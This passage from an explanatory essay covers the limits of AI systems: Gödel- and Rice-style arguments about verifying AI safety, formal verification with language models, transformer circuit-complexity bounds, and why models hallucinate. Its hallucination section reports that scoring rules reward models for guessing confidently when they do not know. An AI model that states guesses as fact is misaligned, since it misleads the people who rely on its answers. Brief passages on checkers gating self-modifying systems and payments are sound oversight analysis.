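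In an earlier exchange, Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, raised a further difficulty with the condition that a theory proves, for each number n, that n is not a proof of 0 = 1 in that theory. Even inconsistent theories meet this condition, because they prove everything. A weak part of PA can prove that every theory with a little arithmetic meets it, even PA with the added axiom "0 = 1". Artemov replied on the same mailing list that he had discussed this condition only to reject it, and that his proposal was different.

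Artemov's 2026 paper describes a selector that exploits the same weakness. The selector checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If it is, the selector derives the required statement from the contradiction, and if not, it verifies the statement by calculation. PA can also prove that this selector always succeeds. Artemov excludes it because it does not come from a genuine informal argument for consistency. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgement, to exclude artificial consistency sentences like Rosser's. This is a fair reply, but it means that the reason to believe PA is consistent lies in the informal argument, since the formal check alone also accepts the artificial selector.

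Selector proofs also have a limit, which Gadsby (2025) discusses in *Properties of Selector Proofs*. PA has selector proofs of the consistency of infinitely many theories stronger than itself, but none for PA + Con(PA) or any stronger theory.

Artemov goes too far in believing that his result dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument and removes a logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. Lucas's argument needs a sentence that the machine does not prove, and PA still does not prove Con(PA) or its Gödel sentence. The argument fails for other reasons. Selector proofs do not help A with its troublesome program either, because Panigrahy and Sharan assume nothing about how A reaches its answers.

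### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to almost everything one might want to know about what programs do:

> If a property of programs depends only on their behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has the property.

"Always returns an even number" is such a property, but "has at most 100 lines" is not, because it concerns the program's text and one can check it by counting lines.

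To see why the theorem covers safety, suppose that a program is unsafe if it ever outputs a certain password, and that some verifier could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones. Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M with its output hidden and then, if M halts, outputs the password. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts, so the verifier would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan give a version involving trust, in which a program asks A whether the program itself is harmless and does something harmful if and only if A answers yes. If A is accurate, always finishes and does no harm itself, the program is harmless, but A can't answer yes.

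Several writers conclude that nobody can verify that an advanced AI is safe. *The verification gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents Rice's and Gödel's theorems as proof that universal verification of AI safety is impossible. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a system cannot be both fully general and certifiably safe.

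Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but it allows a proof that one particular program is safe. It also allows a method that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell" and is always right when it gives a verdict. Such a method will answer "can't tell" for some safe programs, but an engineer who needs a safe program can discard those and write another.

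Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a fixed, finite system at a given moment. His main concern is systems that rewrite themselves, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. But engineers can build a system that makes a change only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the change is safe. Such a system must forgo some safe changes, and Gumbau Mezquita regards this kind of restriction as a sacrifice of generality. The loss is real, but the system can still change a great deal. Löb's theorem becomes a problem if the system may also replace the checker, since the checker's logic cannot prove that an equally strong replacement is sound.

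### Proofs about particular programs

Engineers were verifying individual programs long before language models could help. A well-known example is seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the engineers needed a proof for only one program. The amount of work required kept others from verifying their own programs.

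Language models have reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this because a model that writes proofs does not have to be reliable, since a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs built from these libraries. The proofs show that each test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not have shown this, because there are more than 2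 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

The project also shows how verifiers work within the limits set by Rice's theorem. Claude did not find a proof for every target, and Anthropic published the statements it left unproved. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs in the code.

In November 2026, a team at Google and Google DeepMind went further and verified a complete security protocol. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that the software behind the messaging service Signal has key security properties, such as authentication. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked.

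These proofs guarantee only what they state. Anthropic's results apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and they do not show that the libraries have no other bugs. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean revealed no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs in places that the proofs did not cover.

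Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part is now stating the right property and describing the program's surroundings accurately, rather than writing proofs. Keles, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), is optimistic about the field but says that hearing a system is "formally verified" does not fill him with confidence, because people mean many different things by it.

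### Why neural networks are harder to verify

Stating the right property is much harder for a language model than for a software library. "Never crashes" has an exact meaning for a program, but "never gives dangerous medical advice" lacks one because the danger depends on what the words mean, who reads them and what is wrong with that person. Nobody has written a formula that separates dangerous replies from safe ones. Panigrahy and Sharan also mention this difficulty and note that it is additional to the one they prove.

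Even a precisely stated property can be hard to prove of a neural network. Engineers who verify an operating system kernel know what each part of the code is for, so they can build the proof from statements about the parts. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody chose any of them for a purpose that could be used in a proof. Neither Gödel's theorem nor Rice's rules out verifying a model with a maximum prompt length, because in principle one could test it on every possible prompt. But if the model distinguishes 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of a thousand tokens each, far too many to test in practice.

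The ordinary software around a model is often easier to verify than the model itself. Suppose a language model handles a company's invoices, and every payment must pass through a small program that refuses amounts above $100 unless an employee has approved them. Engineers can prove that this program always enforces the limit, whatever the model writes. They still have to make sure the model has no other way to move the money.

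## Limits on how much a model can compute per answer

Diagonal arguments apply to every program, whatever its design. Language models are also limited by their design, because they do only a bounded amount of computation before producing each token.

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers, for example 32. In each layer, every position takes in information from earlier positions (a process called attention) and does a short calculation on the result. The last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is the same whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or for the result of a thousand-step calculation. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work on,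 but each layer processes them all at once, so no position can use another's result from the same layer.

### Shallow circuits

Computer scientists describe this kind of parallel work with circuits. A circuit consists of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. Its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, where MAJORITY outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

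Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming its numerical precision grows at most logarithmically with the prompt's length. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations. Nearly everyone believes TC⁰ is smaller, but an August 2026 survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, lists the question as open.

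A version of the shell game shows what makes a problem hard for a transformer. Five cups stand in a row, somebody repeatedly swaps two of them, and the model must give the final order.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1st and 2nd places | B A C D E |
| 2nd and 3rd places | B C A D E |
| 1st and 5th places | E C A D B |
| 2nd and 3rd places | E A C D B |

Anyone can do this with a pencil, one swap at a time, but several people working in parallel can do it faster. With four swaps, one person combines the first two into a single rearrangement, another combines the last two, and a third combines the results. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

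A transformer might still have a shortcut, because a MAJORITY gate can take in the whole list at once. With two cups, the shortcut is to check whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Nobody has found one for five cups. David Barrington showed in 1986 that every problem in the class NC¹ can be translated into a question about rearranging five objects. (NC¹ circuits have gates with at most two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.) A constant-depth method for five cups would therefore give one for all of NC¹, which most experts think is impossible.

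*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that tracking a chess position is equally hard in some notations. *M²RNN* (2026) adds the task of following what a program does, and gives this as a reason to develop recurrent networks, which update a stored state as they read. It places these tasks beyond transformers that write no intermediate steps, but this result depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

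One limit needs no such assumption. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that such a transformer can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits without MAJORITY gates can solve. These circuits cannot tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

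All these results are about inputs of unlimited length. A model may track 50 swaps perfectly without contradicting the theorem, which implies only that the model fails at some length, without specifying that length.

### More layers or more written steps

In 2025 the same researchers estimated the length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer with about 4 log₂ n + 5 layers can follow n rearrangements by combining them in pairs. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for 107 rearrangements and 80 layers for about 440,000. (These figures ignore a rounding step in their formula, which strictly guarantees 64 and about 262,000.)

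They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded how far into a sequence each one stayed at least 95% accurate. It took about 4.8 more layers to double that distance. Doubling the width of the layers helped much less, adding only about seven rearrangements.

A model can also write down intermediate results, a method known as chain of thought. After each swap, it writes the new order of the cups. To write the order after swap 38, it needs only swap 38 and the order it wrote after swap 37, so a few layers are enough. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so the calculation can continue as long as the model keeps writing.

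How much this helps depends on the number of steps. The table combines results from Li and colleagues, the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, and Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). These results apply to slightly idealized transformers with a fixed number of layers.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
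| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | The five cups, and any task that means keeping track of a fixed number of possible states |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because there are few enough texts of that length for a circuit to try them all in parallel. With more steps, the model can imitate a Turing machine by writing down each of its moves. To find the symbol on a square of the tape, it looks back to the last time the machine visited that square.

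Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Transformers that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Those that wrote out the partial results could solve the task. A third group saw the same partial results during training but could not write them down when answering, and did not solve it well. So the benefit came from writing the results down, not only from the extra information in training. The theory also explains an earlier finding that writing a row of dots before the answer does not help, since dots do not carry the result of one step to the next.

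A model can also add steps without writing them out, by running some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that such looped transformers can do any deterministic calculation that written steps allow, with as many repetitions as there would be written steps.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding only correct final answers can lead a transformer to work in steps if the training data are right.

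### Hallucination Stations

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, drew a much stronger conclusion from the limit on work per token. They estimated that a model does about N² · d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is how many numbers represent each token. In their test, a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, regardless of its content. They argued that a model cannot correctly do a task that needs more operations than it performs. Their theorem states that if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

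The premise is correct, since a task that requires a trillion operations can't be done with a billion. But the 109 billion operations count only one pass through the layers, at roughly two per parameter for each token, and one pass produces one token of the answer. Each further token takes about 6 billion more operations, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes more than 6 trillion.

The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem shows that some problems solvable in, say, n³ steps cannot be solved in n², but not that any particular task is one of them. For example, multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices, one of the tasks Sikka and Sikka cite, takes a million multiplications by the school method. The prompt has to contain 20,000 numbers, so N² alone is at least 400 million, and by their formula the model does far more operations than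 the task requires. Sikka and Sikka also treat counting the strings of length k that can be formed from n tokens as being as hard as listing them all, but the count is nᵏ, which a model can work out without listing any.

Sikka and Sikka would count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model had not carried out the task as specified, which is not the word's ordinary meaning. A lack of computing time can prevent a model from finding the answer, but it does not force the model to state a wrong one, because the model can reply that the calculation is too long to do directly.

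They expected the limit to hold even for models that reason at length before answering, for two reasons. The first was that the basic operation still has the same complexity. This does not show that the limit holds, because many small operations add up to a large one, and with polynomially many written steps a transformer can solve every problem in P. The second reason, that the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many complex tasks, is correct for any fixed budget. They cited a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks the shortest solution has more than a million moves, so a person writing it out would also give up. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that failures on such tasks reveal little about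 reasoning, because a model may have run out of room for its answer.

A model with access to a computer can write and run a short program that solves the puzzle. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems may overcome the limits, and that several models working together can do more than a single model. But their theorem also covers agents based on language models, which commonly use tools and work through many steps.

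They also claimed that one agent cannot check another's work on a task beyond this limit, because checking would take at least as long as the task. But checking often takes much less time. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two n × n matrices without recomputing it. His test multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and compares the results, which takes only about n² operations. If the product is wrong, each test detects the error at least half the time, so ten tests miss it less than once in a thousand.

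Their main example is the travelling salesperson problem, specifically confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every other route would mean examining about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, but they reach this figure by ruling out faster methods. A 1962 algorithm that stores the best route through each subset of the cities needs roughly 400 million steps, less than 1% of the operations in their 17-token test. No known method is fast for every large set of cities, so in practice neither people nor models will be able to check some answers.

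### Reasoning without a guarantee

Other critics argue that no amount of computation would make a language model reason. *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?* (Cheng, 2025) claims that the way these models work means they can never achieve "true correct reasoning". According to *Beyond Formalism*, a blog post that disputes the paper, Cheng argues that a model chooses tokens statistically and has no built-in way to evaluate whether a conclusion follows.

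Cheng also sets a demanding standard for when a conclusion follows from its premises. On the classical account, an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. "Snow is white, so 7 is prime" passes this test because 7 cannot fail to be prime. In an earlier paper, *Automated Generation of Massive Reasonable Empirical Theorems by Forward Reasoning* (2024), Cheng also required the premises to be relevant to the conclusion and rejected logics in which a contradiction implies everything. Mathematicians ordinarily use such a logic, so a model that reasons as they do could fail to meet Cheng's standard.

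Cheng is right that models have no built-in guarantee of validity, but that doesn't mean they can't produce valid arguments. Cheng wrote in 2024 that the correctness of an argument depends on the connection between its premises and its conclusion. That connection is the same whether a logician, a student or a language model wrote the argument. Reserving the word "reasoning" for processes with a built-in guarantee would also exclude people, since they make mistakes in proofs.

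Arkoudas and Batzoglou used their benchmark, ProofGrid, to test how well models write and repair proofs in a simple formal language. A program checks every step, so a proof that passes is valid. The problems use abstract symbols, so models can't rely on remembered facts. Among models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on one basic proof-writing task, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%.

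In the same tests, models often made an invalid step in the middle of a proof and then rejected that step when the researchers presented it separately. Many models were also overconfident on a task that required filling gaps in proofs, so their stated confidence was not a reliable sign of validity. When a proof must be guaranteed valid, a separate proof checker can provide that guarantee.

### How these limits differ from incompleteness

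The five-cups problem is decidable. A program of a few lines solves it for any number of swaps, and Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the right answer in every case. A transformer that answers at once fails when there are too many swaps for its number of layers, but its designers can add layers, let it write down intermediate results or give it a computer. Extra computation of this kind would not help PA prove its own consistency.

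The two kinds of limit are related, because the time hierarchy theorem also has a diagonal proof. The proof builds a program that runs other programs for a limited time and gives the opposite answer, much like the program in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about time limits. No program that stays within that limit can solve the resulting problem, but a slower one can, whereas no program can solve the halting problem however long it runs.

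Undecidability arises when a model's answer has no length limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a proof from 2026 that transformers with the standard form of attention can then imitate any Turing machine, so the halting problem applies to them. A fixed limit on answer length removes this problem because the model always stops.

Engineers can also measure resource limits. Based on a line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their experimental results, a transformer with 24 layers should be able to follow about 300 rearrangements before its accuracy drops below 95%, and one with 29 layers about twice as many.

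## Why models guess when they do not know

More layers or more written steps help a model with a long calculation, but they can't supply a birthday it has never read. In May 2025 the computer scientist Adam Kalai asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. Mistakes like this come from how developers train and test models, not from self-reference or hard computation.

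### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict text. They focused on arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from a rule, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. By contrast, a reader can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers compared.

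The argument uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how often the next item in a sample will be new. The estimate is the share of items seen so far that have appeared exactly once. If one item is removed from the sample at random, it is new compared with the rest only if it appeared once, so the share of such items is roughly the chance that one more item would be new.

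Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about famous people whose birthdays come up repeatedly, and 200 are about people whose birthdays come up once. About 20% of further birthday statements will then be new to the model. A good predictor therefore keeps about 20% of its probability for unseen birthdays. It has no information about which of these are right, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. So when people use the model to write text, nearly every birthday it draws from that 20% is false.

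Kalai and Vempala proved that, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. They assumed that the training text contains no errors and that unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true. The third term is negligible for facts like the sandwich, which have a vast number of false alternatives. For birthdays it is about 0.8, so this version of the bound guarantees nothing about them, although the reasoning behind it still applies.

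A base model is "calibrated" in the sense used here if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text. In the ordinary sense, a speaker is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unseen birthday could be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but it would predict text badly, because people who write about a birthday rarely say they don't know the date.

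Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem gives no reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times. It also doesn't explain invented academic references, a notorious fault of models at the time, because researchers advertise their publications and nearly every real reference appears in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggested that such errors might come from a model's limited capacity.

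As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the framework counts anything that the source of the training documents could produce as a fact, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" whenever it makes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The bound concerns false statements in the ordinary sense only if the source contains the relevant truths and no errors.

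### From judging statements to writing them

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, extended the argument to errors of every kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compared writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in their imaginary test come from real text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any base model can be made to take this test. If there are E possible errors, one counts the model as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues proved that

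error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. The proof is short. For a model with δ = 0, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose the model accepts a share s of the errors. There are s × E of these, each with a probability above 1/E, so they make up at least a share s of what the model writes.
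2. Suppose the model also rejects valid statements that make up a share r of real text. Because the model is calibrated, statements with such low probabilities also make up a share r of its own writing.
3. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that share, since there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be false.
4. So the model writes falsehoods at a rate of at least s + r − V/E. Errors and valid statements each make up half of the test, so the model misjudges (s + r)/2 of it, and s + r is twice that.

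A base model will therefore make errors wherever it can't tell valid statements from plausible errors. Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows learnable patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't recognise a wrong one unless it has seen the correction.

A model may also be unable to capture a pattern that exists. In the 1980s many language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" correctly, because it uses only "out of" in each case. If both prompts are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model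 that reasons in writing, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

For arbitrary facts, they proved a new version of the 2023 bound that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid reply. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

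With a singleton rate of 20%, as in the birthday example, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%. Subtracting both from 20% gives a minimum error rate of 18%. This is the basis for the paper's rule of thumb that if a fifth of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about a fifth wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher general minimum.

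The singleton rate is a share of all the training examples, so a birthday that appears 500 times counts 500 times in the total. The rule of thumb also assumes that people ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training data. A model can do much better if users mostly ask about Einstein than if they mostly ask about their neighbours.

### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training tends to make it so. Suppose the model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold. Its predictions would then improve if all those probabilities were multiplied by the same number and the rest were rescaled. A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment will usually have made it by the end of training. Kalai and colleagues also reprint charts showing that GPT-4 was well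 calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the later stages of training and less so afterwards. The charts fit the explanation, although calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the quantity in the theorem.

Assuming that the training text has no errors makes the bound more cautious, since a model that learns from mistaken text may repeat the mistakes as well. The theorem about arbitrary facts also assumes that the correct answers are independent. If birthdays could be inferred from other information in the training text, a model could do better than the singleton rate.

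A system can avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a small database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, does well-formed sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it predicts text very poorly. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Under Xu and colleagues' stricter definition, the system's refusals would still count as hallucinations.

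Companies train base models further before selling them as chatbots, partly to reduce false statements. This training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure, so there must be another reason that chatbots still guess so much.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare their models. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that knows the same facts but admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing a hallucination.

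Most exams give students the same incentive to guess. But Kalai and colleagues argue that people also learn outside school that a confident mistake can have bad consequences, while language models are always being tested. They think adding a few hallucination tests would change little as long as the most influential rankings still reward guessing.

This is a plausible account of developers' incentives, but the paper does not include an experiment in which changing the scoring made a model guess less. In its post about the paper, OpenAI also acknowledges that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Tests have an effect if developers train or select models to score well on them.

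The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and put it in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for answering when the model is 60% or 80% sure.

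| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

The American SAT once penalized wrong answers, and Indian entrance exams such as the JEE have too. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests for models, such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs, to do the same and to state the penalty openly. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best under every confidence threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas a hidden penalty favors a cautious model under one threshold and a bold model under another. Testers could then raise the stated threshold and check whether the model makes fewer errors.

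The method works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right, which can be much easier than knowing the answer. In an example from OpenAI's post, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. Searching the web supplies missing facts, but under the usual scoring a model still does best to guess when the search finds nothing. The rule is also cruder for long answers, because it would count both a biography with one wrong date and an entirely invented one as errors.

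### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test that records whether a model answers each factual question correctly, incorrectly or not at all. In 2025 OpenAI used the test to compare two of its models. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows apply the proposed scoring to 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
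| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if errors cost 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | −56 | −201 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. In every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more and got only two more right. Gpt-5-thinking-mini was still far from reliable, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. The negative scores are somewhat unfair to both models, since nobody had told them that errors would lose points.

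### How much current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis adopted a similar scoring rule in November 2025, two months after the paper appeared. Its test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions about subjects including law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave one point for a right answer, subtracted one for a wrong answer and gave zero for declining to answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

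The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or refused to answer. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of its answers were false. On SimpleQA, the same calculation gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

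In October 2026 the rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model (effort setting) | Hallucination rate | Questions answered correctly | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
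|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | At least about 65% | At most about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | About 65% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | About 59% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | At most about 48% | 2% to 4% |

The last two columns follow from the firm's other results. A net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 and Carbon had net scores of 48 and 54, which, together with their hallucination rates, determine both percentages. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so it was at least as accurate as Opus 5.5. The third-best net score was 46, and Argon was not in the top three, so its net score was at most 46. Since Argon gave so few wrong answers, its accuracy can't have been above about 48%.

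Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers, and each company has its own. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that "high" was Argon's top setting, so comparing it with another company's "max" does not put Argon at an obvious disadvantage. But the models may still have done different amounts of reasoning.

The four models differ mainly in what they do when they lack the answer. One guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it fails to get right, and another on 4%. The diagonal theorems can't explain this difference because they apply equally to all four models. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain it either, since the two models with the highest hallucination rates also gave the most correct answers.

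Two versions of an earlier Google model show more directly that a developer can greatly reduce guessing without making a model know more. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 3 Pro. Yet both models answered about 55% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. We can't tell from these figures how Google reduced the rate, or whether the new scoring contributed. OpenAI's model has the highest hallucination rate of the four in the table, although OpenAI published the case for penalising guesses.

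Some rankings have begun to penalize wrong guesses. In Artificial Analysis' main index, which combines nine tests, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for another 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With these weights, a model with Carbon's results could expect to raise its index score by answering one more question only if it were at least about 60% sure of the answer. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning that counts only right answers, so a wrong guess on that test still doesn't lower the score.

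A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. Argon made the fewest errors of the four models but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. If only right answers count, Opus 5.5 is the better choice, ahead of Carbon by about six or seven percentage points, but Carbon does better when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

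## What machine mathematics shows about human insight

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. Many of these systems worked with a program that checks proofs line by line. Lucas and Penrose held that human mathematical insight goes beyond computation. Whether these results count against them depends on what they thought machines would be unable to do.

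### What Lucas and Penrose predicted

Lucas predicted very little about what machines could prove, because even a machine that proved every famous conjecture would still have a Gödel sentence. In his formal argument, Penrose likewise names no ordinary theorem that a program must fail to prove.

Penrose also thought that understanding requires awareness, and that no computer can properly simulate the physical process behind awareness. An article in Plus magazine quotes him as saying that a simulation might fool somebody for a while within a limited framework, but that "ultimately the machine would give itself away". Because "ultimately" sets no deadline, no success by a machine can strictly refute this. Still, anyone who shares his view should expect machines to do badly at problems that require understanding and not just calculation.

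### The chess position of 2017

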